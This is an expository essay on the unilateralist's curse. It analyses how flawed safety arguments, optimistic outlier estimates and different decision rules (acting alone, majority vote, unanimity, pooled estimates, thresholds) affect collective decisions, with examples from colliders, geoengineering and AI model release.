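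Ord and colleagues think the chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. They cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of articles would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Such errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

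Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might create matter or black holes that would destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put one such risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of around thirty steps. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in each step would give the argument a 0.3 percent chance of failing. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or the stars. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

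But their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than before. The case is good evidence that expert safety arguments contain flaws, but it doesn't show that those flaws tend to hide disasters. The formula depends just as much on P(X given not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. If that probability is also one in a billion, a flaw in the argument doesn't change the overall risk estimate.

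Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk close to zero, allowing for errors in the report will almost always raise the probability, because nearly any other figure would be higher. For risks in general, uncertainty can lower a probability as easily as raise it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. It is hard to believe that any argument about new physics could be that reliable. Using several independent arguments can reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail, and Ord and colleagues praise Mangano's analysis for combining three.

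The correction has little effect on moderate risks. Ord and colleagues say that it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The correction matters most for people who put the risk far lower than everyone else, and they are the ones who decide when any single developer can go ahead. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 0.01 percent but accepts a 10 percent chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. Its overall estimate should be just over 1 percent, barely enough to stop it in the earlier example. If it put both the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw at one in a thousand, its estimate would hardly change and it would go ahead.

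### Extreme estimates as signs of unreliability

The lowest risk estimate in a group is also more likely to rest on a flawed argument than an estimate chosen at random. Suppose that each of twenty developers independently has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that causes it to miss nearly all of the risk, and that sound estimates never come out that low. There is then an 18 percent chance that at least one developer makes the mistake and that the lowest estimate, which decides the outcome, is flawed.

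Denrell and Liu developed a more general version of this idea in 2012, in a model of success and skill. Success is usually at least weak evidence of merit, but *A normative theory of luck*, summarizing the model, explains that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances. If early success makes later success more likely, a lucky start can outweigh ability, and the most successful people may then be less able on average than those who did somewhat less well. Earlier models by March implied only that expected merit stops rising above a certain level of success.

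The same thing can happen with estimates when their reliability varies and nobody knows which ones are reliable. Take a company whose projects are worth $20 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. Nine in ten of its estimates have a normal error with an sd of $5 million, but one in ten has an sd of $50 million, and the company can't tell them apart. Weighting the two possibilities by how likely each is to produce a given estimate gives the average true value of projects with that estimate:

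| Estimate ($ million) | Chance that the estimate is an unreliable one | Average true value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 27.7 |
| 40 | 10% | 34.5 |
| 50 | 43% | 34.2 |
| 60 | 92% | 24.1 |

A project estimated at $60 million is worth less on average than one estimated at $30 million, because an accurate assessor would almost never report a figure that high. Shrinking estimates preserves their order when they are equally noisy, but here it changes the order. A company that picks the highest estimate can therefore choose a worse project as well as expect too much from it.

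This conclusion depends on true values being less spread out than the worst errors. If one project in a hundred were worth $60 million or more, a very high estimate would often be correct, and a company that dismissed such estimates would miss its best opportunities. Similarly, a developer whose risk estimate is far below everyone else's may have found a real reason to think its system is safe, but others have no grounds for assuming so until they have checked the argument.

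## When acting on the most optimistic estimate does net harm

The trigger probabilities calculated so far assume that the action is harmful. But actors who can act alone can also do good things that others have wrongly rejected. Useful free software, for example, needs only one person who thinks it worth writing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar benefit of acting alone: if a single state finds ways to handle the alignment problem (making AI systems do what people intend) and shares them, other states will probably adopt them. Whether the freedom to act alone does net harm therefore depends on the average effect of all the actions people might take, good and bad.

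### The average payoff

Suppose that the true values of possible actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that half the actions are good. Each actor's error is an independent draw from the same distribution. Bostrom and colleagues make these assumptions when they work out how cautious actors should be, but here the actors are naive. An action with true value v goes ahead with probability 1 − Φ(−v)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x. To get the average payoff, we multiply this probability by v, weight the result by φ(v), the density of actions with that value, and add up over all values:

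average payoff = ∫ v × [1 − Φ(−v)ᴺ] × φ(v) dv

The 1 in the brackets contributes nothing, because the average action is worth zero. Integrating the rest by parts, using the fact that −v × φ(v) is the derivative of φ(v), gives

average payoff = N × ∫ Φ(−v)ᴺ⁻¹ × φ(v)² dv

For one actor this is the integral of φ(v)², which is 1/(2√π), or 0.28. An actor who knew every true value would take all the good actions and none of the bad ones, for an average of 0.40. The middle column of the table gives the results for larger groups, and the outer columns repeat the calculation for populations in which the average action is worth −1 or +1:

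| Naive actors | Average action worth −1 | Average action worth 0 | Average action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| 10 | −0.36 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| 20 | −0.51 | 0.09 | 1.01 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

In the middle column, adding a second actor does no net harm. The second actor changes the outcome only by going ahead with an action that the first declined. This happens exactly as often for an action worth +x as for one worth −x, so these actions are worth zero on average. A third actor can change the outcome only for actions that the first two both declined, and those are harmful on average.

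A single actor gains 0.34 from good actions and loses 0.06 on bad ones. Five actors gain almost all of the 0.40 available from good actions, but they lose 0.19 on bad ones. Almost no good actions then remain, so additional actors add mostly bad ones. A very large group takes almost every action, so the average payoff approaches the value of the average action, which is zero.

When the average action is worth −1, only 16 percent of actions are good, and even one naive actor loses a little. The loss comes from ignoring how rare good actions are, not from selection among actors. A lone actor who allowed for that rarity by acting only on estimates above +1 would gain about 0.03. When the average action is worth +1, a large group of naive actors does slightly better than one, because it takes good actions that one actor would have missed, and their value outweighs the harm from the occasional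 disaster.

### How much harm a mistake does

The normal model treats gains and losses symmetrically. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, let them differ. A share a of projects is good and brings a gain of G, while the rest are bad and bring a loss of L. An assessor approves a good project with probability p and a bad one with a lower probability q. Giving a second assessor the power to approve projects that the first has rejected adds

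a × G × p(1 − p) − (1 − a) × L × q(1 − q)

on average. Sah and Stiglitz show that the sign of this expression also settles whether one approval should be enough or the project should need both. In either case the question is whether projects that divide the two assessors are worth having.

Suppose that nine in ten projects are good and that assessors judge 84 percent of projects of either kind correctly. Letting one assessor decide is worthwhile if the loss from a bad project is less than about 47 times the gain from a good one. Adding a second assessor who can act alone is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 9 times the gain, and for a third the limit is 1.7 times. For a fourth, the limit is about a third of the gain, because the fourth assessor's decision matters only for projects that the other three have rejected. Larger losses are often easier to recognise, which makes assessors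 less likely to approve bad projects and raises these limits, but not if the assessors miss the danger entirely.

Whether mistakes can be undone matters for the same reason, and it can determine whether five actors do better or worse than one, even if their errors stay the same. In the normal model with an average action worth zero, if someone notices each harmful action early enough to prevent nine tenths of its harm, five naive actors achieve 0.38 and one achieves 0.33. If the harm instead spreads until it is twice as large, five actors achieve only 0.02 and one achieves 0.22.

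Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the conditions favouring organisations where one approval is enough "appear to be more plausible". This supports decentralised economies, but the 1985 paper adds that the case for stricter review may be stronger if one organisation's decision affects the productivity of others' projects. A failed attempt to cool the planet would harm everyone, whereas a failed restaurant loses money for its owners and lenders and then closes.

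A market also differs from a crowd of individuals who can each act alone, because most firms screen projects internally before they invest. Suppose there are two firms, each with two assessors who must both approve a project, and each assessor is 84 percent accurate, as assumed above. At least one firm will take up 91 percent of good projects and 5 percent of bad ones, whereas a single assessor would approve 84 percent and 16 percent. If all four assessors could act alone, nearly every good project would go ahead, but so would half of the bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove that repeating this arrangement at more and more levels can bring the errors arbitrarily close to zero, limited only by the cost of the assessors. The proof assumes that the assessors' errors are independent, so it doesn't apply if every firm believes the same mistaken forecast.

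### The record of mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. The objection they take most seriously is that mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. They concede that it is not at all clear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle.

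They were franker in their 2013 working paper, where they wrote that the principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 article omits Galileo but still discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, the result would have been that he should keep quiet.

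Hornbein (2020) makes the opposing case more forcefully in the online essay *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*. He adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Hornbein argues that finding a better way of doing anything is already hard, and that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lost funding, lawsuits and prison. He argues that another general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, he thinks that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are at most a small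 part of the problem. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from the specific harm it would do.

Most of these examples don't fit the model of the curse very well, because the model assumes shared goals. The people who stood in Schindler's and Tubman's way had different goals, not just lower estimates of the same value. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* makes this point about Galileo, whose opponents in the Church had different values, and about Ellsberg, many of whose colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. Petrov held back, so he is a better example of someone checking a harmful action than of someone acting alone. Semmelweis does fit, since his colleagues presumably also wanted their patients to live. But hand-washing took little effort, and a hospital that found it useless could have stopped.

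The claim about weapons is also doubtful. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues don't say whether he was wrong to speak, but he was a well-meaning individual making an important decision.

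Bostrom and colleagues also reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This would explain why mavericks look good in hindsight, but it doesn't show that they did net harm, since a few very large successes can outweigh many small failures. For Ellsberg, they suggest that the imagined vote might include outsiders, such as the American public. That gives the answer most people want, but people could justify almost any action if they were free to choose the imagined voters.

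A better reply is that two opposite errors may have partly cancelled each other out. If scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, the unilateralist's curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2013 paper also suggests that humanity may simply have been lucky. Many separate gambles on new ideas would be unlikely to succeed by luck alone, but these may have amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, which happened to win.

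The two explanations lead to different advice. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people still defer too much, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think the balance in science has probably shifted since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality. Hornbein thinks the old pressures are as strong as ever. The historical examples can't settle this, because neither side has counted how often acting alone failed.

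### Searching for a rare success

A group searching for something can gain from having members who ignore the majority. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) models eight people looking for a prize hidden in one of sixteen boxes. Each person receives a clue that points to the right box 20 percent of the time, and each can open one box. If all eight follow their own clues, the chance that at least one finds the prize is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. If they pool their clues and all open the box that the most clues point to, the chance falls to 38 percent. The pooled recommendation is nearly twice as accurate as a single clue, but the group checks only one box. Even without clues, opening eight different boxes would succeed half the time.

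Conformity therefore wastes effort when a group needs only one success. The best strategy in the model is to share the clues and then send each person to a different one of the eight most promising boxes, which succeeds 86 percent of the time. This is modestly better than private search, but it requires a coordinator. The advantage of private search also depends on independent clues. When each searcher has a 95 percent chance of copying a common source, private search finds the prize only 26 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for consensus.

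Opening a wrong box does no harm in this model. Suppose instead that each wrong box does some harm, counted once however many people open it. Private searchers open 6.2 different boxes on average, of which 5.3 are wrong. The consensus group opens only one, which is wrong 62 percent of the time. If the harm from a wrong box is more than about 10 percent of the prize's value, consensus has the higher average payoff. Above about 16 percent, private search does net harm.

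Entrepreneurs usually stay within such a limit. Armstrong points out that a market needs people to pursue ideas that most others consider worthless, even though most of those ideas are. Each founder should therefore expect to fail, probably, but the curse isn't a good reason to discourage entrepreneurship. More generally, he argues that courts, markets and universities often put people's biases and errors to good use, so society doesn't depend on everyone reasoning well. His malaria researcher, for instance, can rely on later trials to catch a dangerous drug.

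Armstrong expects this protection to fail where institutions have had little chance to learn. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The scientists involved defended it with internal reviews and appeals to the value of knowledge, which work well enough for ordinary research but were not designed for a small chance of a pandemic. In another example, lead in petrol, nobody could correct the designer's mistake because governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to regulate pollution. He also thinks a harmful new technology is easier to regulate after release if it comes from a small company, because a very large one can put a popular product in front of so many people at once that a later ban is unlikely to succeed.

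A small developer loses this excuse if it publishes an AI model for anyone to download, because it can't take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can bypass such a model's safeguards, for instance by training it further. It also finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Each developer therefore has to rely largely on its own estimate of a model's benefits and harms, which for a drug would be tested in clinical trials.

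## Decision rules from one actor to unanimity

Many groups require more than one favourable estimate before they act. Under a *k-of-N rule*, an action goes ahead only if at least k of the N actors favour it. If k is 1, any actor can go ahead alone, like a developer who publishes a model without anyone else's agreement. If k equals N, any actor can block the action.

If a group acts when at least k of its members' estimates are above zero, the kth highest estimate determines whether it acts. Among five nations with independent normal errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high and the second highest 0.50. The third is right on average, and the fourth and fifth are too low by 0.50 and 1.16. Raising k therefore makes the group more cautious even if no nation changes its estimate.

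If each actor independently favours the action with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is the sum, for every j from k to N, of

N!/(j!(N − j)!) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

Each term is the chance that exactly j actors favour the action. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, base their analysis of committees on this formula. For five actors, it gives these results:

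| Actors who must agree | Action worth −1 sd goes ahead | Action worth +1 sd is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

The last column has the same numbers in reverse order, because an error of more than 1 sd is equally likely in either direction. Requiring a second supporter prevents most of the harmful actions and costs almost nothing in good ones. Going from three supporters to four has the opposite effect: it stops only 3 percent more of the harmful actions but 15 percent more of the good ones. (The table assumes that everyone votes on their own estimate. Rational voters may have reason not to under unanimity, where their approval matters only if everyone else approves.)

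### Vetoes

Under unanimity, one pessimist is more likely to block a worthwhile project in a larger group. If twenty nations all had to consent to a project worth +1 sd, at least one would block it 97 percent of the time.

A United Nations Security Council resolution on a substantive matter needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. A permanent member with a mildly unfavourable view can abstain instead of blocking the resolution.

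Bostrom and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union often used its veto in the UN's early years to keep out new members. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Governments usually defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. For instance, the United States argued in 2011 that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks.

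If random errors caused most vetoes, each member's vetoes would probably be scattered over many subjects. These examples concern the vetoing states' allies and rivals, which suggests that interests matter a good deal. Lasting differences in values or beliefs could produce the same pattern, so the record can't show how many vetoes were honest mistakes, the only ones that better information would prevent.

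Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, analyse a proposer who needs the consent of several people with different preferences. The proposer can treat this as a problem of persuading only the person least likely to accept. Among the Security Council's permanent members, that would be the one with the strongest objection, although a resolution also needs nine votes in total.

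The power to spoil a joint project can also benefit people outside the group. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mafia cartel that any boss can destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet analysed a majority vote between two options, one of which is right. Suppose that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Then a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to choose correctly, and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

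The unilateralist's curse is the reverse of this result in the sense that the same additional assessors make one rule safer and the other more dangerous. For an action worth −1 sd, each assessor is right 84 percent of the time:

| Number of actors | Goes ahead if one is enough | Goes ahead under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |
| 21 | 97% | 0.01% |

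Majority voting relies on the middle estimate, which, like the average, tends to move closer to the true value as the group grows.

Other rules share this advantage with a majority. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a very large committee makes almost no errors if the required share of approvals, k/N, is between the chance that a member approves a bad project and the chance that a member approves a good one. In our example, any share between 16 and 84 percent would work. Requiring a fixed number of supporters eventually fails as the group grows, because that number becomes too small a share. Requiring two supporters works fairly well for five nations, but with twenty, the harmful project goes ahead 85 percent of the time.

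The range of workable shares is much narrower for nearly neutral actions. Each assessor favours an action worth −0.1 sd 46 percent of the time and one worth +0.1 sd 54 percent of the time, so the required share must lie between those figures. If errors are symmetric, one half is the only share that works for actions of every value.

The theorem also requires voters who are right more often than not. If a shared bias leads each voter to favour a harmful project 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among five people approves it 68 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 approves it 98 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that voters need to be right more than half the time only on average, and that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between votes.

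### The best number of approvals

The best k depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. As in Sah and Stiglitz's earlier model, a is the share of good proposals, G is the gain from a good one, L is the loss from a bad one, and each assessor approves a good proposal with probability p and a bad one with probability q.

Consider the proposals that exactly k of N assessors approve. Requiring k approvals lets them through, and requiring k + 1 stops them. They are worth accepting on average if

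a × G × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ > (1 − a) × L × qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

or, after rearranging, if

(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ᴺ⁻ᵏ > β, where β = (1 − a)L/(aG)

The left-hand side measures how strongly k approvals and N − k refusals favour the proposal. It increases with k, so the best rule uses the smallest k that satisfies the inequality. If β is 1, accepting every proposal without review breaks even. A larger share of bad proposals or a larger loss raises β and therefore the best k.

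If assessors judge 84 percent of proposals of either kind correctly, each approval multiplies the left-hand side by 5.3 and each refusal divides it by 5.3. For five assessors, the best rule depends on how many times larger the loss from a bad proposal is than the gain from a good one:

| Best number of approvals | One in ten proposals bad | Half bad | Nine in ten bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss under 0.06 times the gain | under 0.007 | under 0.0007 |
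| 2 | 0.06 to 1.7 | 0.007 to 0.19 | 0.0007 to 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.7 to 48 | 0.19 to 5.3 | 0.02 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 48 to 1,340 | 5.3 to 149 | 0.6 to 17 |
| 5 | over 1,340 | over 149 | over 17 |

Letting any one of the five act alone is best only if a bad proposal does very little harm compared with the benefit of a good one. Requiring unanimity is best only if a bad proposal does very great harm or most proposals are bad. At the extremes, accepting or rejecting everything without review is better still.

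When assessors are equally accurate, the decision depends only on how many more approve than refuse. If β is 100, approvals must outnumber refusals by at least three, because 5.3³ is the first power of 5.3 above 100. That means four votes out of five, 12 out of 21, or 52 out of 101. Similarly, Sah and Stiglitz find that when both kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members become more accurate. A large group can therefore be very cautious without requiring near-unanimity.

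The best decision rule changes if the two kinds of error are not equally likely. Suppose assessors approve half of the good proposals but only one in a hundred bad ones. An approval is then strong evidence that a proposal is good, while a refusal is only weak evidence that it is bad. With five such assessors and a β of 1, one approval is enough to justify going ahead. Someone acting alone may therefore be justified if their favourable judgement rests on evidence that a bad proposal would almost never produce.

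### Markets and bureaucracies

Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a *polyarchy* if any one unit can approve a project and a *hierarchy* if every unit must. A market resembles a polyarchy because an inventor rejected by one firm can try another. A bureaucracy is a hierarchy if each level has to approve a project. If units are equally accurate in both, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

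These organisations can also save effort by reviewing projects one unit at a time. A hierarchy stops at the first refusal. With five levels and 84 percent accuracy, it reviews a bad project 1.2 times on average and a good one 3.6 times, while a committee of five always makes five reviews. A polyarchy stops at the first approval, so its two averages are reversed. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that costly reviews favour both forms over committees, though reviewing in sequence takes longer. An organisation may therefore reasonably prefer a chain of vetoes even if a committee would choose better.

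So far we have treated the units' error rates as fixed, but units can respond to the decision rule by changing how favourable an estimate they require. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz show that units in a polyarchy should require more favourable estimates than units in a hierarchy, and that this adjustment can change which organisation does better.

Suppose that good projects are worth +1 and bad ones −1, and that errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and +2. Only good projects can then produce estimates above +1, and half of them do. If more than two thirds of projects are bad, two units in a polyarchy do best to accept only estimates above +1. They approve no bad projects, and because each good project gets two chances, they approve three quarters of the good ones. A two-level hierarchy does best when one level approves everything and the other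 accepts only estimates above +1, which approves just half of the good projects. The polyarchy therefore does better in this example, whereas with fixed error rates a high share of bad projects favoured the hierarchy. The example depends on errors having an upper limit; with normal errors, no standard would keep out every bad project.

### Voting, pooling and leaving it to one person

Bostrom and colleagues plot the expected payoff for five actors under several rules, for actions of different true values. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and the average action is worth zero, averaging over all actions gives:

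| Rule for five actors | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Any one can act | 0.21 |
| One designated decider | 0.28 |
| Two must agree | 0.32 |
| Majority vote | 0.35 |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 0.36 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.40 |

In *Unilateralist*, a message to a mailing list, Sandberg (2012) describes the improvements as successive halvings of the loss compared with perfect knowledge, which is somewhat generous. Leaving the decision to one person cuts the loss from 0.19 to 0.12, and a majority vote cuts it to about 0.05. Pooling the estimates then helps only slightly, as he says.

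Bostrom and colleagues imagine a designated-decider rule under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. This removes the selection effect without any discussion of the action, but it ignores the other four estimates and gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement. Designating the most accurate assessor would be more sensible. If that person's errors were half as large as everyone else's, the payoff would be 0.36, slightly higher than under a majority vote of the five.

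A vote records only whether each estimate is above zero, so it discards information that pooling uses. But it also limits the damage from a single huge mistake. In the first example, only nation A of the five favoured the project. If it had mistakenly reported +500 billion dollars instead of +5 billion, the average would have risen from −10 to +89 billion and the group would have gone ahead, while the vote would have stayed at four to one against. Pooling also gives actors a reason to exaggerate if they know the group will average their figures.

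When good and bad actions are equally common, requiring four supporters out of five does as well as requiring two, and requiring unanimity does as badly as letting anyone act alone. If the average action is worth −1, requiring a majority or four out of five yields about 0.05, compared with −0.22 when any one actor can act. Which reasonable voting rule a group uses therefore matters much less than whether it has one. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* likewise concludes that even rational, altruistic actors can do far better with a majority vote than by deciding separately.

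Any such rule depends on compliance. Suppose four nations accept a majority decision, but the fifth acts whenever its own estimate is above zero. The chance that a project worth −1 sd goes ahead then rises from 3 to 17 percent, slightly more than if one nation had decided for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might reasonably deny the fifth a vote, since it won't give up any authority in return. Excluding the fifth nation may encourage it to comply, but doesn't prevent it from acting.

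Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines.

A vote is harder to arrange when the action is to publish dangerous information, because the voters may have to learn the information to judge it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position could imagine a vote among those able to act and go ahead only if they expect a majority in favour. This would work as well as a real vote if everyone predicted the others' views correctly. People who overestimate how many others agree with them would still act too often, though less often than if they ignored the others.

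### What shared errors do to each rule

A climate model that all five nations use affects every rule, but in different directions. Suppose that half the variance of each nation's error is shared and that both parts of the error are normal. For a project worth −1 sd, the chance that it goes ahead changes as follows:

| Rule for five nations | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
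| Any one can act | 58% | 41% |
| Two must agree | 18% | 21% |
| One designated decider | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 10% |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 5% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 1.5% |

Sharing errors makes the group less likely to contain any mistaken optimist but more likely to contain several. If the errors were entirely shared, all five estimates would be the same and every rule would give a 16 percent chance of error. With partly shared errors, the chance of wrongly blocking a project worth +1 sd is 41 percent under unanimity and 11 percent under majority vote.

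The average payoff in the last comparison also depends less on the rule. It rises from 0.21 to 0.25 when any one actor can act alone, and falls from 0.35 to 0.31 under majority vote. Voting is still better, but its advantage shrinks by more than half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that real voters violate the assumption of independence. The usual theorem concludes that large crowds are infallible, and they replace it with a weaker one in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Their *Jury Theorems* (2016) describes a fundamental tension between the assumptions of independence and competence. The climate model shows how this tension can arise. Given the model's error, the nations' remaining errors are independent. But if the model overrates the project by more than 1 sd, each nation is more likely than not to favour it, and adding voters makes a wrong decision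 more likely.

When half the variance in the nations' errors is shared, even a majority of a million nations would approve the harmful project about 8 percent of the time. A majority of five nations with fully independent errors of the same total size would approve it 3 percent of the time.

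## Correcting an estimate for having been the deciding one

A vote needs somebody to organise it and everybody to comply. Nations that can't arrange one may still avoid the curse if each corrects its own estimate, much as a careful bidder shades its bid. Bostrom and colleagues reason that a nation's choice affects the outcome only if all the others decline, because if anyone else goes ahead, the planet cools whatever this nation does. Each nation should therefore estimate what the cooling would be worth if all the others had declined, and go ahead only if that value is above zero. This is *conditioning on being decisive*, and a nation can do it without knowing what the others have decided.

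In the made-up example, nation A estimated the cooling at +5 billion dollars. If the true values of such projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 billion, the same as the nations' errors, shrinkage halves A's estimate to +2.5 billion. But if the other four nations are naive, A is decisive only when all four of their estimates are below zero. When A estimates +5 billion and four equally competent nations consider the project harmful, it is worth −6.7 billion on average, so A should hold back.

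Sharing evidence would be better still, though conditioning on being decisive can be done without communication. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that rational people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues note doubts about how far the theorem applies in practice, partly because people may start from different priors.

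### The best common threshold

A's correction depends on how the others decide. A naive nation declines only if its estimate is below zero. A careful nation may also decline when its estimate is mildly favourable, so its refusal is weaker evidence against the project. Bostrom and colleagues therefore look for the threshold T that works best when each of the N actors acts only if its estimate is above T. True values and errors are again both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

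A small change in T makes a difference only when one actor's estimate is right at T and all the others are below it. If actions in that position are worth more than zero on average, the threshold is too high, and if they are worth less, it is too low. At the best threshold they are worth exactly zero on average:

∫ v × φ(v) × φ(T − v) × Φ(T − v)ᴺ⁻¹ dv = 0

The three factors after v are how common actions of value v are, how likely an actor is to estimate T for such an action, and how likely the others' estimates are to be below T. For two actors, the condition simplifies to

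(T/2) × Φ(T/√6) = φ(T/√6)/√6

T/2 is the actor's own estimate after shrinkage, and the right-hand side comes from the other actor's refusal. The two sides are equal at T = 0.54. An actor with that estimate would expect the action to be worth 0.27 if no one else could act, but taking the other actor's refusal into account lowers this to zero.

Bostrom and colleagues give thresholds of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same condition gives the others in this table, where all values are in standard deviations:

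| Actors | Average overshoot of the highest estimate | Best common threshold | Average payoff if naive | Average payoff with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The best threshold, T, is only slightly below the average overshoot of the highest estimate. The group acts when its highest estimate passes T, and for an action worth exactly zero, that estimate equals the overshoot on average. In this model, adding actors improves results if they are careful but eventually worsens them if they are naive.

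For the five nations, the best threshold is about 11.3 billion dollars. A project worth −10 billion then goes ahead 8 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the nations are naive. A project worth +10 billion fails to go ahead 5 percent of the time with the threshold. The threshold does better than a single designated nation, but not as well as a majority vote.

### Why no actor gains by deviating

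A common threshold would be less useful if a nation could do more good by quietly departing from it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that this can't happen when the actors want the same outcomes, are equally likely to receive any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. If they all follow the rule that does best when everyone follows it, no single actor can do better by switching to another rule, which makes the result a Nash equilibrium.

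To see why, suppose that one of five nations could raise the average payoff by 100 million dollars by switching to a different rule. If it switched at random on one occasion in a thousand, it would raise the average payoff by 100,000 dollars. If all five did this independently, they would gain about 500,000 dollars, ignoring occasions when several switched at once. Those occasions could be harmful, but halving the chance of switching makes them about a quarter as frequent and only halves the gain. With a small enough chance, switching at random would therefore be a better common rule than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the best.

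*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) had already derived related results for voters with shared goals. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to all games in which the players receive the same payoff. The paper was written with AI systems in mind, where many copies of a program may follow the same rule.

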